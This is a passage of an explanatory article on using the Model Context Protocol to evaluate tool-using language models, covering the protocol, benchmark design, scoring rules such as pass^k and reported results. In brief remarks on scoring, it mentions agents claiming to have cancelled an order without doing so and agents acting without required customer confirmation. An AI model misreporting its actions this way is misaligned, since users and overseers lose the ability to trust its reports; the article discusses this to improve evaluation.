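# The Model Context Protocol as a harness for evaluating tool-using language models

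## How the protocol works and what an evaluation harness does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since added support for it to their products. A program that follows the protocol can list its tools in a standard format, and any application that also follows the protocol can call them.

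MCP was designed for product developers. Since 2025 evaluators have used it too, because it lets them connect a model to a working calendar, code repository or database through the interface that products use. Before that, they usually wrote stand-in tools with prepared replies. How much evaluators can learn about a model from a tool-use test depends on which tools the model sees, what those tools return, and how the evaluators check the outcome.

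### The tool-calling loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather or edit a file unless other software does that for it. In tool calling, the software adds a description of each available tool to the model's input. The model can then reply with a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments to pass to it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the input and runs the model again.

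For example, a model might be given the question "Is it warmer in Oslo or in Bergen right now?" and a single tool, `weather_current`, that accepts a place name. The model requests the weather for Oslo, and the software fetches it and returns 4°C. The model then requests the weather for Bergen and gets 7°C. On the next pass, it has both temperatures and answers "Bergen".

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on calls or time. The agent scaffold consists of the prompt, the loop, any memory and the adapter that turns model output into tool calls. The scaffold can affect how well the model performs. For example, if it deletes old results to save space, a model looking up the temperatures in Oslo and then Bergen may lose the first before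 it gets the second.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connector. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents the protocol as a solution to this problem. Connecting ten applications to twenty services could require two hundred connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the standard once, for a total of thirty implementations.

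The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* (2025) defines three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. The MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "search files" or "create issue". The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients.

A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it through the standard input and output streams. The client reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The messages have the same format either way.

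A server's replies can change even if it runs locally. A local program that passes questions on to an online weather service is a live server, meaning one that reaches a working service, so its replies can change from day to day. A local program that searches a folder of test files will give the same answer every time if the evaluator restores the folder between runs.

### One exchange, message by message

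MCP messages use JSON-RPC 2.0, a simple convention for calling functions in another program. A request carries a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the reply repeats the identifier so that the client can match the two. A notification has no identifier and expects no reply. Under the November 2025 version of the protocol, the Oslo question produces this sequence:

1. The client sends `initialize`, with the protocol version it uses and the optional features it supports. The server replies with its own version and features. If the two have no version in common, the connection should end. Otherwise the client sends a short notification that it is ready.
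2. The client sends `tools/list`. The server returns an array of tool definitions, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema that sets out the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and puts them in front of the model.
3. The model picks `weather_current`. The host passes the choice to the right client, which sends `tools/call`:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
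 "params": {"name": "weather_current", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo"}}}
```

4. The server runs the tool and returns a result under the same identifier, here a line of text with the temperature. The host adds that text to the model's input.
5. Some time later the server's operator adds a forecast tool. The server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and the client normally responds by asking for the list again.

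The model produces no MCP messages. The host gives it tool descriptions and results, and the protocol does not specify how the host must present them. Two hosts connected to the same server can therefore present it to a model differently. For example, if two servers each offer a tool named `search`, the host should rename them to avoid a clash, and hosts can do so in different ways.

The protocol also gives clients some choice in how they handle errors. The specification page for tools, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but they may choose whether to pass on protocol errors. A model that misspells a tool's name may therefore get a chance to correct it in one scaffold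 but not in another.

### History and versions

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed MCP at Anthropic from the summer of 2024, and the company published it on 25 November with ready-made servers for services including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, beginning with its toolkit for building agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google followed soon after, according to Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP among its founding projects. Anthropic donated MCP to the new foundation and promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that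 the governance model would stay the same, with the existing maintainers in charge. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers.

Use of the protocol has since grown a great deal. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the official software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds download packages repeatedly, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of the number of developers.

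The protocol names its versions by date:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First release |
| 2025-03-26 | Remote servers and authorization |
| 2025-06-18 | Structured tool output; servers can ask the user for information |
| 2025-11-25 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| 2026-07-28 | No opening handshake or sessions; cacheable tool lists; a formal system of extensions |

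The current version, from July 2026, removes step 1 of the exchange above. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so a server can process it without information from earlier requests. A client can send a new optional request, `server/discover`, to learn in advance what a server supports. Servers can still notify clients when the tool list changes, but according to the newer edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, clients have to subscribe to these notices, and delivery is not guaranteed.

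The most useful change in the release for evaluators is probably that a server's tool list must no longer differ between connections or change because of earlier requests. The list may still change over time or depend on the caller's permissions. Two models tested at the same moment with the same credentials should therefore get the same tools, but the rule doesn't guarantee this for tests a month apart. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must also state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, so a harness that stores lists can be using a slightly old one.

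The release also changed what a model must do to use some tools. Previously, a server with a shopping basket could tie the basket to the session. Now the server returns an identifier when it creates the basket, and the model has to copy that identifier into every later call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports that this works better than hidden session state, but gives no figures. Even so, a model can now fail a task by omitting or miscopying the identifier. An MCP test score is therefore hard to interpret unless the protocol and server versions are reported with it.

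The maintainers have deprecated three features, including "sampling", which lets a server request text from the client's model, but all three will work for at least twelve months. An optional extension now handles longer-running jobs. Authorization is still designed for a person who approves access in a browser. An evaluation harness runs unattended, so for now its operators have to arrange accounts and access tokens beforehand. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists a standard identity for unattended agents as a priority. The maintainers plan two releases a year from 2027, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March as the date of the next release.

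### The parts of a tool-use test

An evaluation harness is the software that sets up a task, connects the model to its tools, records the run and scores it. It is distinct from the scaffold, although in practice one code base often contains both. A tool-use test needs five things:

- A request, which is what the user wants. It may name the tools to use or leave the model to work that out.
- A starting state: the files, records and accounts as they stand before the run. A test that changes anything needs a way to restore it.
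- A set of tools, with their definitions. Some may be distractors, tools that the model sees but the task does not need.
- A record of the run, with every call, argument and reply in order. Without it nobody can tell a wrong answer from a broken server.
- A scoring rule, which turns the record, the final answer or the final state into a pass or a fail.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers. Its requests don't mention any server or tool. For each task, the model sees 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them. The servers run in containers, sealed software environments that the harness restarts between evaluation runs. A human expert has recorded one working sequence of calls for each task, but the harness does not compare the model's calls with it. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's work, checks the final answer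 against a list of factual claims. The model passes the task if its answer covers at least 75% of them.

That rule gives credit for any route to the right answer. It works well for questions but less well for actions, because a model can report that it has cancelled an order without having done so. The usual remedy is a state check, a program that inspects what the agent changed, such as a file or a database record. State checks don't cover how the agent made the change, including whether it asked permission first.

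### What the early benchmarks fixed

Evaluators had been testing tool use for well over a year before MCP existed, mostly with what are now called fixed benchmarks. An evaluator can fix three things separately: the tool list, so that every model sees the same definitions; the replies, so that the same call in the same state always returns the same thing; and the tasks together with their correct answers. In the Oslo example, the temperature, and therefore the correct answer, can still change even if the definition of `weather_current` and the question are fixed.

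In 2023, Minghao Li and colleagues published API-Bank, a benchmark with a fixed set of 73 tools for everyday jobs such as managing a calendar. They ran the tools on prepared data and annotated dialogues with the calls a correct assistant would make. In the easier setting, the model was given the tools it needed. In the harder ones, it had to find them with a search tool and sometimes plan several calls, so this early benchmark already tested tool discovery.

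Yujia Qin and colleagues built ToolBench the same year from more than 16,000 web services on RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and used ChatGPT to write instructions that called for them. The tool definitions were saved at one point in time, but the calls went to the real services. Because a task could be solved in many ways and the services' replies could change, the benchmark had no answer key for each task, and an LLM judged whether a run had succeeded. ToolBench resembles today's tests on live servers in its changing replies and lack of fixed answers.

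The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2024, originally tested a much narrower skill. A typical item gave the model a question and one or more function definitions. The scoring program parsed the model's call and compared its structure with a set of acceptable calls. Most items never ran the function, so the model had no reply to read and respond to. This method takes few resources, is repeatable, and isolates one thing that agents must get right, but it cannot show whether a model would notice an error message and try again. Later versions added multi-turn tasks on simulated services. Auditors have since found duplication and scoring errors in BFCL.

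*τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that in both ToolBench and BFCL, the user supplied everything in one opening instruction. Real customers rarely give all their information at once. In *τ-bench*, the agent acts as a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline and has a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, working from a hidden description of what that person wants.

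The retail half has 115 tasks, 15 tools and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Each tool is a Python function that reads or changes the database deterministically. A run scores 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has given the customer all the required information, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if both aren't possible, will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the bottle's return is its only change to the database and its messages contain two particular sums of money.

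This only works if each task has a single correct outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 model and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved for ambiguous instructions. They also acknowledge that state checks can miss policy violations, since an agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm can still score 1. Auditors later found scoring errors in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

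| Benchmark | Tool list | Replies | Tasks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | Fixed | Fixed, from prepared data | Fixed, as annotated calls |
| ToolBench | Fixed snapshot | Live | Requests fixed, answers left to an LLM judge |
| BFCL (original form) | Fixed for each question | Mostly none | Fixed, as acceptable calls |
| τ-bench | Fixed | Fixed by code and starting database | Fixed end state; the customer's wording varies |

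### Pass rate and pass^k

The main result is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solves. When each task is run several times, the pass rate is the average success rate across tasks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and the average doesn't show how often this happens. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the share of tasks that a model solves in all of *k* independent attempts. The similarly named pass@k, an older measure, counts tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts. It suits work where a checker can pick out a successful attempt, such as code with automatic tests. Consistency matters more for work like handling refunds, because a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by other attempts that would have succeeded.

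With *n* runs of a task and *c* successes, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* runs, drawn at random from the *n* without replacement, are all successes. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives an estimate that is too high on average when *n* is small.

Suppose two models each attempt three tasks four times. Model A solves the tasks 4, 2 and 2 times. Model B solves them 4, 4 and 0 times.

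| | Pass rate | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 67% | 44% | 33% | 100% |
| Model B | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The four runs of Model A's second task form six possible pairs, and only one pair consists of two successes, so the task's pass^2 is 1/6. The third task also scores 1/6 and the first scores 1, so Model A's average is 44%. The two models have the same pass rate, but Model B is better for anyone whose work consists of the first two tasks, and Model A is better for anyone who can check the results and retry.

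In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, while its pass^8, the rate of solving a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. Those scores are long out of date, but they show how much a model's results can vary between runs with the same tools, database and customer instructions. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model was evidently reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

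## What a shared protocol lets an evaluator do

An evaluator can measure pass rates and pass^k with hand-written tools, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench. The main reason to use MCP instead is that it saves work, because other people have already written the servers and a harness can connect them to any model that supports tool calling.

### Fewer adapters

MCP reduces the number of connectors that evaluators need, just as it does for product developers. M models and N services need about M + N adapters instead of M × N. For the 20 models and 36 servers that Bandi and colleagues tested, that means about 56 adapters instead of 720. Adding a 21st model would require one more adapter instead of 36.

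Comparing against 720 exaggerates the saving. The 20 models came from six providers, and models from one provider can usually share an adapter, so a fairer comparison is 42 against 216. A sensible team wouldn't write even 216, because it could define its tools once in a private format and translate that format for each provider, which also takes about M + N pieces of code. But it would still have to write the connectors for all 36 services itself. With MCP, every team can use the same connectors, and often the company that runs the service maintains them.

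The evaluator still has to connect the models, because MCP doesn't cover the link between the host and the model. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 127 tasks on five services, used the LiteLLM software library to convert tool definitions into OpenAI's format and pass requests to each provider. This kind of conversion can fail. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) could not test Google's Gemini models with native tool calling, because the models' parser could not handle the servers' tool descriptions. It tested Gemini only with ReAct, an older method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and tool requests.

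The choice between ReAct and native tool calling had a large effect on some scores. The open model Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 64.7% of the MCP-AgentBench queries with ReAct, the best result of all. It solved only 40.2% with native tool calling, often because it failed to make a call when it needed one. Claude 4 Sonnet did better with native calling, solving 58.0% compared with 49.2% with ReAct. The servers and queries were the same each time, so a shared protocol does not guarantee that every model is connected to the tools equally well.

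### Servers written for users

MCP also lets evaluators test models on software that people use at work. Wu and colleagues connected models to the official servers for GitHub and the note-taking service Notion, and to commonly used servers for files, databases and web browsing. They argue that earlier benchmarks with custom wrappers or research interfaces do not reproduce how production systems behave.

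Guo and colleagues started with 369 candidate servers from MCP registries and community lists. Three people spent seven days checking them and kept 33, which together offer 188 tools. Servers had to be stable, ready to run, mainly text-based and stateless, meaning they carry nothing over from one query to the next. The team rejected stateful servers because setting up and resetting their state would have made the tests hard to reproduce. I think excluding them is a serious restriction, since much office work consists of changing records that persist.

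An evaluator can also use MCP without live servers by borrowing only their tool definitions. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark with a nearly identical name, puts simulated tools behind definitions taken from real MCP servers. The model gets realistic names and descriptions, and the test does not depend on an outside service.

### Swapping servers under the same tasks

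If a task states a goal and its check inspects the resulting state, an evaluator can replace the server without rewriting the task or the check. Wu and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 on their 23 GitHub tasks, running each task four times. The model succeeded in 15 of 92 attempts (16.3%) with GitHub's official server and 29 of 92 (31.5%) with a server from the company KlavisAI. On Notion tasks, its success rate was 21.4% with the official server and 34.8% with an alternative.

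The differences were smaller for the PostgreSQL database, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 48.8% of tasks with the standard server, and 52.4% and 54.8% with two others. The larger gap is five successes in 84 attempts, which could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the servers differ in how they present their tools and word their error messages. The better servers also tended to use fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it is unclear which one mattered. The results do show that a score on "GitHub tasks" depends on the server as well as the model.

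### One format for every call

Because all MCP tool calls have the same format, an evaluator can use one program to log and count them across all services. In MCPMark, for example, Kimi K2 averaged about 26 calls per task and solved 22% of tasks, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort averaged 20 calls and solved 53%. Both are 2025 models, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing that a high number of calls is not necessarily a sign of thoroughness.

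Even with a shared format, one server may return a neat table and another several pages of text, so working out why a run failed requires some knowledge of the service. MCP messages leave out the model's reasoning and the cost of running it, so the harness has to record those separately. It also has to save the MCP messages, because the protocol does not require anyone to keep them.

### Testing on an organisation's own servers

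A public benchmark can't include a company's internal billing system. If the company has an MCP server for that system, it can connect the server to the same harness and write its own tasks or generate them automatically.

GitHub tests models this way on the server it develops. *Measuring what matters* describes a set of requests, each with the tool and arguments the engineers expect. One request is for the number of issues (reports of bugs or requested changes) that people opened in a repository in April 2025. The expected call is to `list_issues`, with the repository and the start date as arguments. The pipeline gives each model the request and the server's tool list, then records which tool and arguments the model chooses.

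Much of the analysis concerns tools that models confuse with each other. In GitHub's worked example, ten requests need `list_issues` and ten need `search_issues`. The model gets the first ten right but also calls `list_issues` for three of the others. It therefore calls `search_issues` for seven of the ten requests that need it, a recall of 70%, and ten of its 13 calls to `list_issues` are correct, a precision of 77%. The engineers can then rewrite the two tools' descriptions and run the test again. When the model chooses the right tool, they also check whether it invented argument names, left out expected or required arguments, or supplied wrong values.

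This is a quick way to catch a bad tool description before it reaches users. But the pipeline tests only single calls and, like most of the original BFCL, never executes them. The expected answers also refer to tools by name, so GitHub would have to rewrite them to test a server with different tools.

### Connecting a general evaluation framework

Evaluators can use MCP in an existing harness such as Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. Its documentation lists the framework's building blocks as datasets, agents, tools and scorers, and MCP servers supply the tools.

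The *Model Context Protocol* guide from the UK AI Security Institute explains how to connect MCP servers to Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Inspect can start a server on the same machine, reach one at a web address, or run one inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the tools can affect, so it suits tools that change files or run code. If the filesystem server is already installed in the sandbox, the test can run without an internet connection. For a server that keeps information in memory, Inspect's standard agent holds the connection open throughout the run.

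The evaluator can give the model all of a server's tools or only some. In the guide's example, the Google Maps server has seven tools, and the model sees only the two that convert between addresses and coordinates. Another example connects a server for the version-control program Git and asks the model for the status of the current folder. This second example takes about a dozen lines of code but includes no scorer, so to get a pass rate, the evaluator would have to decide what counts as a correct answer and write a check for it.

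### One task from reset to score

A file task from MCPMark shows how much the evaluator still has to build. The model starts with a desktop folder of documents in various formats. It must extract contact details from the documents, save them in a CSV file (a plain-text table), analyse them and write its answer in a text file.

| Step | What the protocol supplies | What the evaluator builds |
|---|---|---|
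| Prepare the folder | Nothing | The files, and code that puts a fresh copy in place |
| Connect the server | Connection rules and a request for the tool list | The isolated environment, the choice of server and its access rights |
| Present the task | Names, descriptions and argument schemas for 14 file tools | The instruction, the choice of tools to show and their conversion for the model |
| Run the agent | The format of each call and result | The loop, a limit of 100 turns and one hour, and the saved record |
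| Score the result | Nothing | A script that checks the two files, their locations and their contents |
| Reset | Nothing | Code that restores the original folder |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed this task in one recorded run. Gemini 2.5 Pro created both files but got their contents wrong, so the script marked its run as a failure. MCP can't detect that kind of mistake, because a successful reply to `write_file` shows only that the server wrote the file, not that the phone numbers in it are correct.

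The Model Context Protocol documentation limits the standard to exchanging context. A server's developer could add a reset tool, but the harness would then have to hide it from the model. Evaluators also need to choose tools carefully. GitHub's official server offered 94 tools when Wu and colleagues used it, and GitHub (2025) later added a setting that lets whoever configures the server specify which tools it exposes. Two evaluators who report using "the GitHub server" may therefore have given their models quite different sets of tools.

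Most of the work is in the right-hand column. Each MCPMark task took experts three to five hours, even with AI assistance, or roughly 380 to 635 hours for all 127. The checking scripts average about 210 lines. The experts also altered the final state of each task by hand to confirm that its script could distinguish success from failure. MCP saves evaluators from writing connectors, but connectors are probably a small part of the work for a benchmark like this one.

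### The argument from real-world usage

Guo and colleagues make a stronger claim for MCP tests, arguing that older benchmarks can rank models misleadingly. They cite reports of real-world use, including rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. They write that these reports indicate Claude 3.7 Sonnet can outperform GPT-4o on complex tasks with tools, and that the models' BFCL rankings can diverge substantially from this. They give no figures for the divergence.

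Usage is weak evidence here. OpenRouter's rankings count the tokens that pass through each model, and developers may choose a model because it is cheap, fast or already set up. Counting tokens also favours models that use a lot of them. In MCP-AgentBench, Claude 4 Sonnet used about 140,000 tokens per query and o3-mini about 37,000, with pass rates of 58% and 50%. If developers gave both models the same number of such queries, Claude would appear almost four times as popular. BFCL could also measure the accuracy of individual calls well and still disagree with a popularity ranking.

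The benchmark's own results are better evidence. The benchmark has 600 queries, divided equally among six categories. Each category pairs either one server or several with a single call, parallel calls, or calls that depend on earlier results. An LLM judge compares each final answer with a reference answer, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 55 of 60 sampled answers. With native tool calling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 53.0% of the queries and GPT-4o solved 30.7%.

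Claude 3.7 Sonnet also helped write the queries and reference answers, which may have given it an advantage, although people checked the material. I doubt this explains the whole gap, because o3-mini also reached 50.0%. The reference answers to time-sensitive questions can go out of date, so a model can give a correct answer and still fail.

Even if GPT-4o really is much worse at these tasks, that mainly supports testing whole tasks instead of single calls, which τ-bench did without MCP. To show that BFCL misleads people who choose models for practical work, Guo and colleagues would need to compare both benchmarks with success rates on real jobs, which they did not collect.

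## Benchmarks built on real servers: tasks, scoring and results

Guo and colleagues built MCP-AgentBench without servers that store changes, because such servers are difficult to reset. MCP-Universe, MCPMark, Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas do include them. All four give a model a request and a set of working MCP servers, let it make dozens of calls if it needs to, and mark the run as a pass or a fail. Their developers chose different ways to write the requests, prepare the accounts and files, and decide whether a run has succeeded.

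*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 231 tasks in six fields, including route planning, financial analysis and 3D design. MCPMark (Wu and colleagues) focuses on five services and on tasks that change something in them. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), or Toolathlon for short, has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, including an online shop, a course-management system and a company database. MCP-Atlas (Bandi and colleagues) is the largest, with 1,000 tasks and 220 tools.

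| Benchmark | Tasks | Servers | Starting state | What decides a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 11 | Mostly live data as it stands | Programs, many of which fetch the correct answer when they score the run |
| MCPMark | 127 | 5 | 38 prepared states | A state check for each task |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 32 | Prepared for 72 tasks | A state check for each task |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 36 | Fixed data where servers store things, live services elsewhere | An LLM judge that marks factual claims |

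### Writing the tasks

Luo and colleagues wrote the MCP-Universe tasks by hand. They replaced any task that a model could easily complete without the servers, or could solve consistently with them within five retries. The low scores of 2025 models on the benchmark partly reflect this filter, which was likely to remove tasks those models found easy.

Ten experts wrote the MCPMark tasks with the help of two AI agents. An expert and the first agent explore a starting state, such as a Notion workspace, and the agent proposes a task. The agent then makes the task harder, for example by removing hints or adding steps, while the expert keeps it realistic. The agent drafts a checking script, the expert completes the task with the second agent's help, and they revise the script until it matches the instruction. Wu and colleagues also rechecked every task that no model had solved, because such a task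 may be impossible rather than hard.

The finished MCPMark instructions average 289 words. Li and colleagues object that instructions like these already contain the plan, which leaves the model less to work out. Their own instructions are short. One asks the agent to update a Notion page of job candidates from a set of résumés, with a special rule for jobs that are no longer open. The agent has to infer from what is already in Notion how to format the entries and where to look up which jobs are open.

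Short requests are closer to how people write but harder to score fairly. If a request has two reasonable readings, a script that accepts only one will fail a competent agent that chose the other. Li and colleagues therefore tried to write tasks in which the existing files and records make clear what the user wants, and experienced members of the team reviewed each task for ambiguity. Building a task took four to six hours, and each round of checking took about five more hours.

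Experts spent 4.6 hours writing each of the 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks. In 98.6% of them, the agent needs tools from at least two servers, while Li and colleagues estimate that about 90% of MCP-Universe tasks involve only one application. Every MCP-Atlas answer has to stay valid throughout the evaluation period, which rules out questions such as which flight is cheapest tonight. Bandi and colleagues published half of the tasks with their answers and kept the other 500 private so that developers can't train models on them.

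The number of tools available to the model varies widely across these benchmarks. MCP-Atlas provides 15 tools per task on average, of which the agent needs about four. Toolathlon provides 70 on average, because its harness loads every tool from each server the task requires. The main MCP-Universe test provides only the relevant servers. When Luo and colleagues instead connected seven servers with 94 tools for every task, the number of location tasks Claude 4 Sonnet completed fell from 10 out of 45 to 5.

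### Preparing the accounts and files

An agent that starts with an empty inbox has an easier job than one that has to find three messages among hundreds. But a realistic inbox is hard to set up on a commercial service. Li and colleagues point out that every team that runs the benchmark would need hundreds of Google accounts to fill a Gmail inbox with messages from hundreds of senders. Someone would also have to restore the inbox before each run.

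Toolathlon runs open-source programs on local machines, using Poste.io for email, Canvas for university courses and WooCommerce for an online shop. In one task, students have emailed Python files as homework. The agent has to run each file, find each student's latest submission and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas. A setup script can create the students, emails and course in advance and delete them afterwards. Each task runs in its own container, so several can run at the same time without interfering with each other. Running all 108 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ten at a time, took about 70 minutes.

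The software is therefore real, but not always what most people use. Li and colleagues also found that many open-source MCP servers had bugs or lacked necessary tools, so they repaired some servers and wrote others themselves. The repairs stop models from failing because of server bugs, but they may also make the scores somewhat higher than the same models would get with the unrepaired servers.

MCPMark's 127 tasks share 38 starting states, which include GitHub repositories with real development histories, popular Notion templates, sample databases and folders like those on an ordinary desktop. The Notion and GitHub tasks use the companies' own remote services, so the reset after each run restores the pages and repositories but does not affect the service itself.

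Scale AI, the company behind MCP-Atlas, loads fixed data into the servers that store files, notes or records. The harness pins each server to an exact software version and allows network access only to the services that the server needs. Those services can still change, and Bandi and colleagues warn that a few tasks may become impossible or trivial over time. They describe their results as a snapshot from May 2026.

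MCP-Universe relies more heavily on live data. Its agents query Google Maps and Yahoo Finance for information that is current on the day of the test. Stock prices can't be reset, so Luo and colleagues accounted for changes in the data when scoring the runs.

### Checking runs with programs

MCP-Universe has 84 different checking programs. Four check only whether the answer is in the requested format. Another 32 compare it with a stored answer that should never change, such as a past stock price. The remaining 48 fetch the correct answer at scoring time. For example, if a task asks how many open issues a GitHub repository has, the program looks up the number after the agent has answered.

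Checking answers against live data lets evaluators ask questions that would otherwise be unusable within a week, such as the price of a flight or the weather in a town. A correct answer can still fail if the price changes between the agent's search and the check, so the check has to run promptly or allow a margin. Both the agent and the checker also need the service to be working.

Models did not clearly do worse when the correct answer changes over time. GPT-5 passed 66.0% of the checks that fetched a fresh answer and 61.9% of those that used a stored one. Some models did struggle with format, and a model can fail a task by presenting the right information in the wrong format. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 98.3% of the format checks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 51.3%.

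The pass rule can also change which model ranks higher. Claude 4 Sonnet passed slightly more of the checks per task than Grok-4 (50.6% against 49.0%), but Grok-4 completed more whole tasks (33.3% against 29.4%).

The scripts for MCPMark and Toolathlon check what the agent has changed. Some Toolathlon scripts compare the result with a stored copy of the correct state. Others first run a reference procedure to get current information, such as train times or the latest list of Nvidia's shareholders, and compare the agent's work with that.

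Luo and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding LLM judges: a judge doesn't know today's prices, and it may favour a certain style of writing. The first objection applies only to a judge that must know the answer itself. The MCP-Atlas judge is given the correct facts, so its own knowledge matters much less, but the task writers can only use facts that will stay true.

### Scoring claim by claim

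For each MCP-Atlas task, experts split the correct answer into separate factual claims. The number ranges from 1 to 23, with an average of 4.7. The judge sees one claim at a time together with the agent's final answer, and marks the claim as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). It accepts most numbers within 5% of the correct one and percentages within one point. The average of the marks is called claim coverage:

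$$\text{coverage} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{m}$$

Here *m* is the number of claims and each *s* is one mark. The run passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

In one published task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising, and for the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" between 2015 and 2023. The paper is on arXiv, a website for research papers, and the campaigns are in a Notion database. The task is harder because the request refers to a single campaign, but three tie for the highest engagement rate.

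The table shows Scale AI's published marks for GLM-4.5 and GPT-5, together with two invented runs.

| Claim | GLM-4.5 | GPT-5 | Invented run A | Invented run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's title | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its abstract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Their three start dates | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Their three localities | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coverage | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
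| Result | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

GLM-4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place and reported that it couldn't find them. Run A found the database but reported only one of the three winners, and failed. Run B reported the tie and the dates and passed, even though it got every locality wrong and the user had explicitly asked for the locality.

How much an agent can get wrong and still pass depends on how many claims the experts split the answer into. With four or five claims, it can miss one completely. With three, it can miss only half of one, and with a single claim it needs full marks. Two tasks of similar difficulty can therefore be graded with different strictness. Changing the judge also moves a model's pass rate by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

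### An overall grade from a judge

An LLM judge can also grade the whole run, including how the agent worked. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for 104 tasks on 28 servers with 250 tools. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks by looking for tools whose output could serve as another tool's input, then rewrote each task as a vaguer request that named no tools. The harness adds ten irrelevant servers to every task. Programs check whether the calls are valid, and o4-mini rates six aspects of the run from 1 to 10, including whether the task is complete, whether the tools were suitable and whether the agent ran independent calls in parallel. The judge rates each run five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the harness averages the ratings.

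GPT-5 came first with an overall score of 0.749, though this doesn't mean it completed 75% of the tasks. It scored 0.677 for completing what the user asked and only 0.339 for efficient use of parallel calls, so a model can lose marks on a task it finished correctly. Three human reviewers gave the judge's ratings an average of 1.43, where 1 means partial agreement and 2 means full agreement. Without the shuffling and averaging, the figure was 1.24. Wang and colleagues also used o4-mini both to write the tasks and to grade the runs, so any error o4-mini makes about a tool could affect both. The overall score is useful for comparing how agents work, but it is a poor measure of how often they succeed.

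### What the models of 2025 managed

The scores for MCP-Universe, MCPMark and Toolathlon in this subsection all date from 2025. Developers have since replaced the models, so the scores don't show what agents can do at the end of 2026. They are still useful for comparing the benchmarks, because several models were tested on all three.

GPT-5 led MCP-Universe in the original paper with 43.7%. By November 2025, the best result on Luo and colleagues' leaderboard was 44.2%, from GPT-5 with more reasoning effort. GPT-5 also led MCPMark with 52.6%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet led Toolathlon with 38.6%.

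Wu and colleagues ran each task four times, and Li and colleagues ran each task three times. Their percentages translate into these numbers of tasks:

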